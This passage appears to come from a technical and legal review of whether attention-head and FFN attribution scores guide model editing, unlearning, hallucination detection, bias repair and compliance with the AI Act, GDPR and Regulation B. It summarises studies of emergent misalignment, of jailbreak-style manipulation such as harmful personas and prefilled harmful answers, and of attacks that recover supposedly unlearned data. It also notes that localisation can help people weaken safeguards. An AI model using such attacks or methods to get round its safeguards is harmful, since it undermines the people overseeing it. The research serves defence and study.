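Computing power is only part of the difficulty. If an investigator keeps a 100-token paragraph fixed, one patched run shows a head's effect on every token. But patching every head of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct would produce 102,400 scores, and these would miss any effect a head had by changing an earlier phrase. If the investigator lets the model rewrite the paragraph instead, the two versions may soon differ so much that their tokens no longer correspond.

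One response is to measure something other than a token. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) studies models fine-tuned on bad advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports. It scores heads by how far they move the model's internal state along a direction associated with the resulting misbehaviour, so no single word has to stand for the whole answer. The choice of direction can also be wrong, so the investigator has to show that it tracks the behaviour. The models have 3 billion parameters, and the main tests of the chosen heads use nine prompts.

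## Whether high-scoring components are useful targets for safety fixes

An engineer who knows which heads and feed-forward layers scored highest for an unwanted output will probably want to change them. *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey by Zhang and colleagues, presents this as a pipeline in which localising is the diagnosis and steering is the intervention. The pipeline assumes that changing a high-scoring component works better than changing a different one, and researchers can test this assumption. A repair also has to work when someone rewords the prompt, without changing unrelated outputs.

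### Where a fact is and where to edit it

ROME, Meng and colleagues' editing method, replaces a fact by changing one matrix in one FFN layer. They chose the layer using causal tracing results averaged over many facts. If tracing shows where to edit, an edit should work best at the layers where tracing locates that particular fact. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, already completed correctly. ROME edits layer 6 of this model by default, but tracing located many of the facts well away from it, in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

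The researchers edited one layer at a time to insert a false answer, such as that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Sweden. They measured success as the rise in the false answer's probability divided by the largest possible rise, so an edit that raises it from 0.20 to 0.80 scores 0.60/0.80, or 0.75. The correlation between a fact's tracing effect and the success of the edit was −0.13 at layer 6 and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

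Those percentages partly reflect how well ROME works. Its average success was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so most of the variation is probably the gap between the last layer and the others, which leaves little for tracing to explain. Other editing methods leave more variation for tracing to explain. Across four methods and five kinds of edit, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing never explained more than another 3.2 percentage points.

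One of the five kinds of edit erased the true fact, and another strengthened it. Location should matter for both, but causal tracing was almost no help with either. Its clearest effect, about 3 points, was on an artificial task that copies the tracing set-up. In that task, the edit makes the model give the right answer even when noise has corrupted the subject. Hase and colleagues say this task has little practical use.

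"Does Localization Inform Editing?" suggests that an edit at one layer can override information that the residual stream accumulates over many others: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." The paper concludes that tracing finds where the model carries information during a run, which need not be the best place to change it. Its evidence comes from short factual prompts and models of up to 6 billion parameters.

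*Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) offers a different explanation, that tracing finds the wrong stage of recall. It distinguishes components that look up a fact and add it to the residual stream from later ones that extract it for the output. Causal tracing and attribution patching score components by their effect on the output, which favours the extraction stage. Editing that stage leaves the lookup stage intact, which the paper argues makes the change less robust.

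The paper counts how many weights each approach changes at each stage. Edits guided by causal tracing or attribution patching changed a larger share of the extraction weights than of the lookup weights. But edits without localisation did the same, so the skew toward extraction may come partly from the editing procedure. The count also can't show that the paper's own choice of components is better, because those are lookup components by definition.

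### Edits at random heads

A successful edit can be misleading evidence that researchers have found the right component, though they often rely on it. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) shows this, starting with an existing method for making a model more truthful. The method trains a probe on each of the 1,024 attention heads in Alpaca-7B, selects the 16 heads whose probes best separate true answers from false ones, and adds a fixed vector to each selected head's output. The test questions came from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions.

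Adding the vectors at the selected heads worked much better than adding them at 16 random heads (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸). The comparison was unfair, though, because the same activations determined both the choice of heads and the vectors. A head whose activations barely separate true from false answers would get a noisy vector. Wang and Veitch therefore trained the best possible edit for each set of heads, using pairs of true and false answers.

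Training edits at the 16 selected heads made the model about as truthful and informative as fine-tuning without any restriction to particular heads. Random sets of 16 heads often did just as well. Training an edit at a single head also matched unrestricted fine-tuning for five of 24 randomly chosen heads, and none of those five had high probe accuracy.

This could reassure an engineer, because a repair may work in many places. It also means that a successful repair to "layer 9, head 6" would be very weak evidence that this head caused the original fault. The selected heads did have a slight advantage on a multiple-choice test, which compares the probabilities the model assigns to fixed true and false answers. Wang and Veitch caution that those probabilities don't determine what the model writes, and they don't treat the advantage as rigorous evidence of localisation.

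### Removing stored information

Unlearning means removing specific information from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. The main reason to use localisation in unlearning is to limit damage to the model's other abilities. If a bank's model has memorised a customer's phone number, for example, an engineer might hope to change only the weights that store it.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, compared three ways of choosing which parts of a model to change. They scored the value vectors in FFN layers (the vectors that individual neurons add to the residual stream) and updated only the top 10%. The models had learned 4,000 questions and answers about fictitious authors and had to forget a tenth of them. The scores below summarise the trade-off between forgetting those answers and retaining the others throughout unlearning. Higher scores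 are better.

| How the researchers chose the value vectors | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.529 | 0.582 |
| By activation | 0.522 | 0.542 |
| MemFlex, which uses gradients | 0.491 | 0.508 |
| WAGLE, which uses weight attribution | 0.525 | 0.517 |

Random selection scored highest on both models, although its lead over WAGLE on Llama was within the variation between random runs. Lee and colleagues also had to adapt MemFlex and WAGLE to score value vectors, so the test may understate how well the original versions work.

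These methods might have failed to find the right vectors. To rule this out, Lee and colleagues chose in advance where the information would be stored. They first trained a model on the answers it should keep. They then trained it on the other answers while updating only a random 10% of the value vectors, which guaranteed that the new information was in those vectors. They ran unlearning on those vectors and, separately, on a different random 10%.

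Updating the right vectors had no clear advantage over updating the wrong ones. With one unlearning method on Llama, the right vectors scored 0.619 and the wrong ones 0.625. Across four methods, two models and two measures, none of the 16 differences had a p-value below 0.3. Each comparison used only five random seeds, so a small benefit could have gone undetected. In another test, the researchers trained the model to reproduce, layer by layer, the FFN outputs of a model that had never learned the unwanted answers. Updating the wrong vectors achieved this about as well as updating the right ones.

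In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion about localisation. They trained models with 1 and 7 billion parameters on personal details of synthetic people, whom they divided into six groups. Training on a group's details could change only a random 5% of the eligible weights assigned to that group, while training on ordinary text could change all the weights. They then tested whether unlearning could remove the details of three groups and keep those of the other three.

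Boglioni and colleagues measured how well each unlearning method targeted the right weights. Their score is the probability that a weight from the storage set shows more sign of the unlearning than a weight from outside it, so 0.5 is chance. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best existing method, SimNPO, scored 0.515. A method allowed to change only weights in the storage set predictably scored much higher, at 0.915.

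The researchers also tried to recover the deleted details by fine-tuning each model on questions about other people. The method given the correct weights to target leaked the fewest email addresses, while two methods that target particular components leaked many. For phone numbers and driver's licence numbers, however, SimNPO resisted the attack as well as the first method did, despite its poor targeting.

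The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Lee and colleagues varied the location and kept the unlearning method the same. In the main *LACUNA* comparison, the method given the correct weights also used a different training objective from its rivals, so location may not account for its whole advantage. *LACUNA* also stored the details to keep and the details to remove in separate weights, which makes precise targeting especially useful, whereas Lee and colleagues let all weights change when training on the material to keep. However, Lee and colleagues did not try to restore the deleted answers by further training, the test in which correct targeting helped most in *LACUNA*.

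Neither study directly supports choosing a head or FFN layer by its attribution score. *LACUNA* scatters each group's details over random individual weights throughout most of the model, so no single component contains them. Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary training may not store memories in a compact place either. They suggest confining sensitive data to particular parts of the model during training, so that engineers would know its location instead of having to estimate it.

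*Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2025) provides another reason to examine weights as well as outputs. It found that existing unlearning methods barely changed the vectors that encode a concept and mostly just suppressed them while the model was running. An engineer who checks only the model's answers could therefore think the knowledge had been deleted when it was still in the weights. Directly ablating the vectors removed the knowledge and made the model less vulnerable to attacks designed to recover it.

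Some later work uses tracing more cautiously. *Where Identity Lives* (2026) studies how to remove information about people from models that process both images and text. It combines causal tracing with weight transplantation and an analysis of interference, because a component can take part in recall without being a good place to edit. The FFN layers it selected mattered for selectively removing the chosen identities. *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) treats localisation as one input to a decision about which parameters to update, and asks whether that choice should change later. The title of *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) refers to the same difficulty, that a static localisation may not suit a model that is still being trained.

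Localisation may be more useful when the goal is to remove a whole ability. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that some capabilities can be located in attention heads, and that ablating those heads removes or modifies them. The paper damaged capabilities in order to locate them, which is a lower standard than removing them reliably. Ablation also can't replace a false answer with a correct one, so a customer whose file the model misreports would need a different fix.

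### Answers that depart from the supplied text

Many organisations give a model documents to answer from, an arrangement called retrieval-augmented generation. The model can still contradict a correct document or add something the document does not support. Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *ReDeEP*, attribute many of these errors to a conflict between the document and what the model learned in training. They score attention heads for use of the document and FFN layers for use of stored knowledge:

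$$\text{context score}=\cos(e,\,x),\qquad \text{knowledge score}=\text{JSD}\big(q_{\text{before}},\,q_{\text{after}}\big)$$

For the context score, they take the 10% of document tokens to which a head attends most. The vector $e$ is the average of those tokens' final-layer vectors, and $x$ is the final-layer vector of the token the model has just produced. For the knowledge score, they convert the residual stream into token probabilities before and after an FFN layer and use the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) to measure how far apart the two sets are. They average both scores over all the tokens in a response.

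Sun and colleagues computed these scores for Llama-2-7B-chat on responses that people had labelled as truthful or hallucinated. The context score was higher on truthful responses for 1,006 of the 1,024 heads. In the later FFN layers, the knowledge score was higher on hallucinated responses. The heads most closely associated with hallucination also tended to copy tokens, with correlations of 0.41 and 0.46 between the two properties.

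For truthful responses, the researchers then added noise to the copying heads' attention and amplified the later FFN layers. Both changes lowered the probability of the truthful text significantly more than the same changes to other heads and layers did. This is good evidence that the components matter for faithful answers, but weaker evidence that the two scores measure what their names suggest.

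The knowledge score, for instance, measures how much an FFN layer changes word probabilities, but not whether the change favors the right word. If a layer lowers the probability of the right word, "steady", from 80% to 40% and raises that of the wrong word, "irregular", from 20% to 60%, it scores 0.086. A layer that makes the reverse change gets the same score. An FFN layer may also change the probabilities by processing the document rather than by recalling anything. The context score has a similar weakness, because it depends on which tokens a head attends to, not on what the head adds to the residual stream. Nearly every head scored higher on truthful responses, which suggests that the score mostly reflects how closely the whole response resembles the document.

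A detector can work well with imperfect measures. *ReDeEP* combines the two scores in a regression, and Sun and colleagues report that it detected hallucinations significantly better than existing methods on two datasets, RAGTruth and Dolly. They also propose a correction, AARF ("Add Attention Reduce FFN"), which strengthens the copying heads' contributions and weakens those of the later FFN layers, and they report that it made LLaMA models more truthful. However, interpreting a document properly also requires stored knowledge. In the loan example, this includes the fact that someone on parental leave usually still has a job, so weakening the FFN layers could make that summary worse.

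In *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering*, Basu, Morariu and colleagues (2025) separated answers drawn from the supplied text from answers drawn from the model's memory. They studied questions whose answer appears word for word in the text. To make a model rely on the text, they changed the answer in it, for instance by placing the Space Needle in New York. To make it rely on memory, they replaced the answer with something meaningless, such as a dash. They then patched components with activations from corrupted prompts to see which ones each kind of answer depended on.

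The circuits for answering from the text and from memory overlapped little. Patching about 10 heads was enough to disrupt almost every answer taken from the text, while disrupting answers from memory took more than 30. FFN layers mattered more for answers from memory in all three models, which fits the division that *ReDeEP* relies on. But in Llama-3-8B, patching just the last FFN layer also disrupted most answers taken from the text. The last layer acts directly on the output, so its high score may be weak evidence of where the answer came from.

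In each model, the researchers found one attention head that points to the part of the text containing the answer. Reading its attention weights requires no extra runs, and Basu and colleagues report that this method identified sources at least as well as the strongest existing methods on several question sets. A user could check the highlighted passage without knowing anything about attention heads.

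The highlight could still mislead that user, because the same head continued to attend strongly to the answer in the text even when the model answered from memory. Sun and colleagues noticed something similar and concluded that hallucinations occur mainly because the model loses information that its heads have already attended to. A highlighted passage is therefore a useful place to start checking an answer, but it does not prove that the answer came from there.

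Basu and colleagues used this to develop a fix that doesn't change any component. They added the passage identified by the head to the prompt, which improved performance by up to 9% on common question-answering datasets. Here the score helped them choose what to put in the prompt. The method suits questions such as "Who is the applicant's employer?", where the file contains the answer. It is less suitable for "irregular income", because that phrase is the model's own description and may not appear in the file.

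### Demographic bias

Attribution scores have identified components involved in gender bias, but changing those components may not be a safe way to remove the bias. Vig and colleagues found ten such heads in GPT-2 small, and Yan and colleagues found larger sets by multi-component tracing. In both studies, replacing the heads' activations with those from the same sentence with the other pronoun changed the model's preferences. That second sentence is usually unavailable in deployment, so an engineer would have to ablate or retrain the heads instead, which could have a different effect.

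Disabling attention heads that carry a stereotype could also reduce the measured bias by making the model worse at following pronouns. In "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", the model has to work out whom "she" refers to, and the heads that respond to the pronoun may be doing this as well as carrying the stereotype. In a hospital, a model that misreads pronouns might attribute a symptom to the wrong person. Before using such a repair in healthcare or hiring, an organisation would need to measure errors for each group and overall accuracy on its own task, and compare the results with those from simpler measures, such as removing names and pronouns from the input.

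### Training a model to resist manipulation

A model may refuse a harmful request but comply when someone surrounds it with misleading text. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, trained models to behave the same way with and without such text. One version matches the model's outputs on the two prompts, while others match internal states, such as the attention weights of every head or the activations inside every feed-forward layer. No version selects components by attribution score, so the comparison shows only whether heads and feed-forward layers in general are good targets.

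| Problem | Matching outputs | Matching attention | Matching FFN activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with a user's mistaken hint | Weakest of the three | Best result | Better than matching outputs |
| Adopting a harmful persona | Stopped it and kept harmless personas well behaved | Partly stopped it | Stopped it but made harmless personas behave worse |
| Continuing a harmful answer that someone else began | Removed the effect of the attack | Failed to train usefully | Failed to train usefully |
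| Signs of distress after repeated rejection | Almost none left | More than before training | More than before training |

The internal targets did well in the first row, where matching attention scored 0.019 for remaining bias and matching FFN activations scored 0.19 (lower is better). In the other rows, matching outputs was safer. Training on internal states to prevent distress also made the model less likely to refuse harmful requests, which tests for distress alone would have missed. The number of models varied by problem, and the distress results come from a single model, Gemma-3-27B.

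Researchers can also monitor one component and change another. When Gautam and colleagues matched FFN activations, they kept the FFN weights frozen and trained only small additions to the attention weights. The training changed what attention passed to the FFN layers until the FFN activations matched. An engineer would therefore not have to edit an FFN layer just because it had a high score.

Localisation can also help people weaken safeguards, because any insight that improves editing is available to those with harmful aims, as Hase and colleagues point out.

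### Predicting when an answer is wrong

Internal features may be more useful for warning people about errors than for repairing them. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, used such features to predict whether a model's answer was correct. In one task, the model must judge whether an item's price lies between two limits. Familiar prompts give prices in dollars, while unfamiliar ones might replace the dollar sign with a lira sign. The model makes more mistakes on the unfamiliar prompts, even though the arithmetic is the same.

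Their strongest method, counterfactual simulation, starts from a known account of how the model solves the task. For prices, the account says that the model compares the item with each limit and then combines the results. The prediction takes these steps:

1. Find the part of the model's internal vectors that carries the intermediate result, using familiar prompts and swaps between them.
2. Run the new prompt, and record both the model's answer and the contents of that part.
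3. Copy those contents into runs on several familiar prompts that the model answered correctly.
4. Check how strongly the altered runs favour the answer that the model gave to the new prompt.

If the new answer was "yes" and the copied contents also produce "yes" in the familiar prompts, the model probably reached its answer in the usual way, and the method predicts that the answer is correct. If the copied contents do not produce "yes", something else in the new prompt may have determined the answer, and the method predicts a mistake.

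Huang and colleagues compared methods based on causal features with the model's own confidence and with ordinary probes. They used five tasks, including the indirect object task and multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and measured how well each method ranked correct answers above incorrect ones. On familiar inputs, the causal methods were about as good as confidence scores or slightly better, which would hardly justify the extra work. They were clearly better on unfamiliar inputs. Counterfactual simulation improved the average ranking score by 13.84% over earlier methods.

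Unlike an edit, a warning of this kind leaves the model unchanged, so it cannot damage the model's other abilities. The bank could send doubtful answers to a person. But it would need labelled examples, a task with a definite right answer and at least a partial account of how the model finds that answer. Checking for a gap of more than 60 days between salary payments might qualify, but judging whether "irregular" is a fair word for that gap would not. A ranking of components would not be enough to build the warning, because the useful features in this study were directions within the model's vectors, which need not match any one head or FFN layer.

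## What the law asks for and which parts a component score can supply

Even if investigators agree that attention head 14 of layer 20 contributed most to the word "irregular" in the loan summary, the applicant, whose salary gap was parental leave, still wants to know why the bank refused her. A regulator may want to know whether the supplier tested the software properly. In the European Union, their rights come mainly from the AI Act, a 2024 law on AI systems, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs personal data. In the United States, the applicant would rely on Regulation B, a federal rule on credit decisions. A component score alone does not satisfy any of the duties in these laws, but it can help meet some of them, mainly those that a supplier owes to regulators.

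### Whether the AI Act covers a loan summary

The AI Act places most of its duties on providers, which develop a system and put it on the market under their own name, and deployers, which use the system in their work. Here the supplier is the provider and the bank is the deployer. The heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists many of these, including systems for evaluating people's creditworthiness.

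The comparison below treats the summariser as high-risk, even if it only summarises files, because it seems to profile people. Article 6(3) exempts some Annex III systems that don't materially influence a decision, such as those that only prepare material for an assessment, but it never exempts a system that profiles people. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025) sets out the GDPR's definition of profiling, which includes using personal data automatically to evaluate someone's economic situation. Software that calls a person's income irregular seems to do that.

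| Duty | Who owes it to whom | What a component score does | What the loan case needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation (AI Act, Article 11 and Annex IV) | Supplier to authorities | Supports | Design choices, test results and known limitations |
| Bias testing (AI Act, Article 10) | Supplier to authorities | Supports | Comparisons of matched files |
| Logs (AI Act, Article 12) | Supplier to authorities and the bank | Misses | A record that lets someone rerun the summary |
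| Interpretable output (AI Act, Article 13) | Supplier to the bank | Misses, unless software translates it | The meaning of "irregular" and the entry behind it |
| Human oversight (AI Act, Article 14) | Supplier and bank | Supports, through warnings | An officer who can check the file and overrule the summary |
| Explanation of a decision (AI Act, Article 86) | Bank to applicant | Misses | How the officer used the summary, and the main grounds for refusal |
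| Meaningful information (GDPR, Article 15(1)(h)) | Bank to applicant | Misses, but can help check the explanation | Which personal data counted, and how |
| Specific reasons (Regulation B) | Lender to applicant | Misses | "Gap in salary payments, March to July" |

### When the high-risk duties begin

The duties for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* of the European Parliament and Council (2026), came into force six days earlier and postponed them to 2 December 2027. The duties for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices, now start on 2 August 2028.

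Some recent accounts give other dates. The review by Chaturvedi and colleagues says the high-risk obligations have applied since August 2026, but the official text contradicts this. usd's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an article for businesses, ties the start to the availability of technical standards, although the regulation as adopted sets fixed dates.

A bank may be able to use an older system without these duties for much longer. Under the amended Article 111, a system already on the market before the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly. The regulation's preamble applies this to a whole type and model, so if one unit was sold in November 2027, identical units sold in 2029 would also be exempt. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Suppliers often replace the underlying language model, which would presumably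 count as a significant change, so a private bank's summariser might not stay exempt for long.

### Documentation and logs

Article 11 requires the provider to write technical documentation before the system goes on the market and to keep it up to date. The documentation must demonstrate compliance and give authorities the information they need to assess it. Annex IV sets the minimum contents, which include the system's general logic, its main design choices, its training data, its test results and measures of potentially discriminatory effects. The Omnibus lets small and medium-sized companies, and some slightly larger ones, use a simplified form.

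Annex IV also requires documentation of "the relevance of the different parameters". This more likely refers to factors such as income or missed payments, because the phrase follows a requirement to state what the system is designed to optimise. An engineer might read it as a requirement for component scores, since "parameters" is the usual word for a model's weights. A table of 1,056 scores for the heads and FFN layers of Llama-3.1-8B would be a poor answer on either reading, because the scores describe particular prompts and an authority could not work out the general logic from them.

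Component scores fit better among the test results. If the supplier claims that an applicant's sex does not affect the summaries, it could include an intervention test and state which files, replacement values and output measure it used. The Act does not require this kind of test, but an authority could examine it along with the other results.

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how it operates. Component scores don't need to be logged, because an investigator can compute them months later, but only with the exact prompt and the version of the model that wrote the summary. The Act specifies minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, so credit software might comply with logs that lack the detail needed to rerun the summary. Providers update models and deployers change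 prompts after release, as Chaturvedi and colleagues point out, so without that detail a regulator could easily examine a different system from the one that wrote "irregular".

Many suppliers build on another company's model and have no access to its internals, so they can't compute component scores. The amended Article 25 requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the supplier needs to comply with the Act. Because the Act doesn't require component scores, the supplier would have a weak argument for using the article to demand access to the model's activations.

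### Interpretable output and human oversight

Article 13 requires the provider to make the system transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe the system's accuracy and limitations and, where applicable, any features that help explain an output. The bank's staff are the ones who need this information. Knowing that the software writes "irregular" after any 60-day gap in salary, whatever the reason, would help a loan officer, but knowing the number of the responsible attention head wouldn't.

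Component analysis can still support this duty if the software presents the results in a form the officer understands. If a source-finding head like those in Basu and colleagues' study also worked on loan files, the software could use it to highlight the line about missing salary payments, and the officer might notice the words "parental leave" beside it. The highlight wouldn't prove that the model had relied on that line.

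In *From Regulation to Interaction*, Dhaini, Ondrus and Kasneci (2025) interviewed eight specialists in law, compliance and AI about explainability under the Act. Several said that the Act doesn't specify what counts as transparent or interpretable. One considered SHAP, a popular method for scoring input features, too technical for most users, and head scores would presumably be even harder to understand. Others worried that companies would adopt superficial explanations just to comply. The researchers contacted 50 people and only these eight took part, so the study is better evidence of what the difficulties are than of how common they are.

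Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it. They must be able to understand its limits, watch for their own tendency to trust it too much, interpret its output correctly, and ignore or override it. The bank must assign this oversight to competent people with the authority to do it. Warnings based on internal features, like those Huang and colleagues tested, could help the officer decide which summaries to check first, but the officer still needs the original file and time to read it.

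Chaturvedi and colleagues found that accountability research often recommends human oversight without stating who reviews the output, what evidence they see or whether they can overrule it. The bank would have to settle all three before a warning could help much.

### The explanation that the bank owes the applicant

Article 86 is the part of the AI Act that most directly concerns the applicant. The current text, given in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of an Annex III system and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision.

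The bank might write that its software described her income as irregular because of a five-month gap in salary payments, and that the officer relied on this description when applying the bank's rule on stable income. She could then challenge the description, the officer's reliance on it or the rule. An investigator can check whether the gap led to the description by removing the gap from the file and running the model again. Only the bank can explain how the officer used the description, because that happened outside the model. Adding the name of a component, such as "head 14 of layer 20", to the letter would give the applicant nothing else to contest.

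It is unclear whether an applicant refused in October 2026 could use Article 86. The Omnibus postpones only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. *Digital Omnibus AI*, a guide by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, warns businesses to check the date of each obligation rather than assume a general extension. Read literally, Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. However, it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are in Section 1 of Chapter III, which does not apply until December 2027. The exemption for older systems might also exclude a summariser that the bank already uses. The applicant would do better to rely on the GDPR if she can.

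### Meaningful information under the GDPR

Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions about them that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. It also entitles them to information about the consequences. If the loan officer really made the decision, the applicant may not have this right.

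The boundary is less clear when the officer nearly always follows the software. In 2023, the Court of Justice held in SCHUFA (C-634/21) that a credit agency's automated score can itself count as the decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The same reasoning might apply to a written summary, although that case concerned a numerical score.

Article 86 of the AI Act could help when the GDPR right does not apply, because it also covers decisions that a person makes based on a system's output. An opinion article from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that Article 86 may have limited practical effect because it remains secondary to the GDPR right. Article 86 does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right, but it could matter a great deal to someone refused a loan by an officer who relied on a system's output.

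The leading case on what counts as meaningful information is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because she failed an automated credit assessment. The company that made the assessment told her it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and claimed that trade secrecy protected the rest. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this explanation was not enough, but the city authority in Vienna declined to enforce the decision. The court that heard her next challenge appointed an expert to determine what the company should disclose.

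The expert's list included the personal data behind each factor, the mathematical formula, the value CK received for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores calculated by the same rule during the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check the company's account. These requirements suit a scorecard that gives points for age or address. A language model has no table of points, and the closest equivalent to the formula would be billions of weights.

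According to the Court of Justice's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025), the organisation must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. It may be appropriate to tell them how far different data would have changed the result. Just handing over an algorithm isn't a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation, and a list of component scores would fail for the same reason.

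For the loan applicant, the bank could rerun the model with the salary gap filled in. If "irregular" disappears from the output and the officer would then have approved the loan, the bank can tell her so, which gives her a fact to dispute.

A component score could still help someone check the explanation. *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*, an article on the German data protection site datenschutz notizen, quotes the Court's phrase "procedure and principles actually applied". A plausible explanation fails this standard if it doesn't match what the system did. Suppose the bank asks the model why it wrote "irregular", and the model names a missed rent payment. If deleting that entry doesn't change the output, the explanation is doubtful. If several entries could each produce the word alone, the investigator could delete them together and use patching to see which information reached the final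 position.

The Court held that an organisation claiming trade secrecy must give the protected material to the supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. The bank therefore can't use secrecy as a general excuse for refusing information. Evidence from component scores is more realistic to give to an authority than to put in a letter to the applicant, because an authority can bring in experts who understand it.

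### Specific reasons for refusing credit in the United States

Regulation B implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974. A lender generally has 30 days after receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must either give its reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. The reasons must be specific, and they must be the principal ones. Citing internal standards or saying that she failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough.

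The official commentary on the rule adds that the reasons must describe factors the lender actually considered. When a person makes the decision, the reasons must relate to the parts of the applicant's record that this person reviewed. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so US law requires less explanation than the EU ruling does. The commentary also states that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to be helpful.

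The real ground was a gap in the applicant's salary payments. If the notice names that gap, she can supply evidence of parental leave. The sample notice in Regulation B lists "temporary or irregular employment" as a possible reason, and the bank might tick that box because it sounds close to "irregular income". That would misdescribe her employment, since she has had the same employer for nine years, and she could end up looking for the wrong documents. Giving "Head 14 of layer 20" as the reason would be even worse, because it doesn't name a factor in her record.

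The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau addressed these problems in two circulars. The first, from 2022, said that a lender cannot excuse a vague notice by pointing to the complexity of its algorithm. The second, from 2023, said that a lender cannot pick the closest reason on the sample form if that reason does not accurately reflect the real one. The bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, so a lender should confirm the status of both circulars before citing them. The duty to give specific reasons comes from the Act and Regulation B, so it does not depend on the circulars.

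### Testing the influence of a protected attribute

A component score is probably most useful to a supplier that needs evidence about discrimination. The simplest test uses two loan files that are identical except for the applicant's sex. If the software writes "irregular" equally often for men and women over many such pairs, the supplier has good evidence that stating an applicant's sex doesn't affect whether the software uses the word on files of that kind.

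Scores for individual components can reveal influences that cancel each other out. In this invented example, each number shows how much a component's direct contribution to the logit difference between "irregular" and "steady" changes when the file says "woman" instead of "man".

| Component | File with full payment history | File with a salary gap |
|---|---|---|
| Head 14 of layer 20 | +0.8 | +0.8 |
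| FFN layer 24 | −0.8 | −0.1 |
| All others combined | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Total | 0.0 | +0.7 |

A supplier that tested only files with full payment histories would see no effect on the output. The head's score would show that information about sex was reaching the final position and that other files might give a different result. The supplier could also find the problem by testing outputs on files with salary gaps, and the score helps it decide what to test.

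Low scores are weaker evidence than high ones, because redundant heads can each score near zero. So a supplier can't show that sex has no influence by listing low scores for all 1,056 components. Changing the applicant's sex in the file tests the joint effect of all the components, so the supplier should start with that test.

Neither test deals fully with parental leave. The model could treat men and women with identical files equally and still penalise gaps caused by leave, which affect more women. Whether this is unlawful indirect discrimination depends on the effect on each group and the bank's justification, and a component score supplies neither. Regulation B separately forbids lenders from assuming that a category of people will have interrupted income because they will have children. Such an assumption would breach the rule even if the applicant had no gap in her file.

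Testing for ethnic or religious bias is harder because the GDPR restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnicity and religion. The Omnibus added Article 4a to the AI Act, which lets providers, and in some cases deployers, use this data to detect and correct bias under strict conditions. One condition is that other data, including synthetic data, would not be effective. Patching usually works on pairs of files that the tester has written, so a supplier would often struggle to justify using real sensitive data for it. The supplier would have a stronger case for using real data to measure the software's effects on actual groups of applicants. Sex is not one of the GDPR's special categories, so testing for sex bias doesn't depend on Article 4a.

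Bodies that enforce equality law could see the test results. Under the amended Article 77, public bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain documentation through the authority that supervises the AI system, if they need it for their work. If the supplier's file included the component test, an equality body could ask why the test covered only full payment histories.

### The case for internal evidence and the legal objections

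*Interpretability as Alignment* argues that regulators need evidence from inside a model, because explanations made afterwards can mislead them. It cites work showing that someone can manipulate SHAP to credit harmless features while the model relies on a sensitive one. It recommends that developers build models from more separable parts and keep internal records that nobody can alter later. A regulator could then trace an output to a circuit and check that a decision rule complies with anti-discrimination law. Insurers and certification bodies could use the same evidence.

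This is a reasonable aim, but the paper supports it with hypothetical examples of use by regulators. It concedes that its design constraints might reduce a model's abilities, and that the necessary tools, training and institutions do not exist at scale. It claims that tracking a model's internal representations would satisfy documentation requirements under frameworks such as the AI Act, but Annex IV also requires information about the system's purpose, data and human oversight, which no internal record can supply. Its proposal to verify "bias detection circuits" across demographic groups would work only if an auditor could identify such a circuit reliably, which is difficult even for the simple tasks that researchers have studied most.

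Legal scholars have long questioned whether affected people need this kind of evidence. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell argued that people need to understand a decision, contest it and learn what would change it. A statement such as "you would have received the loan if your salary payments had been continuous" can help with all three without explaining the model's internals. The Court of Justice's suggestion about different data is similar.

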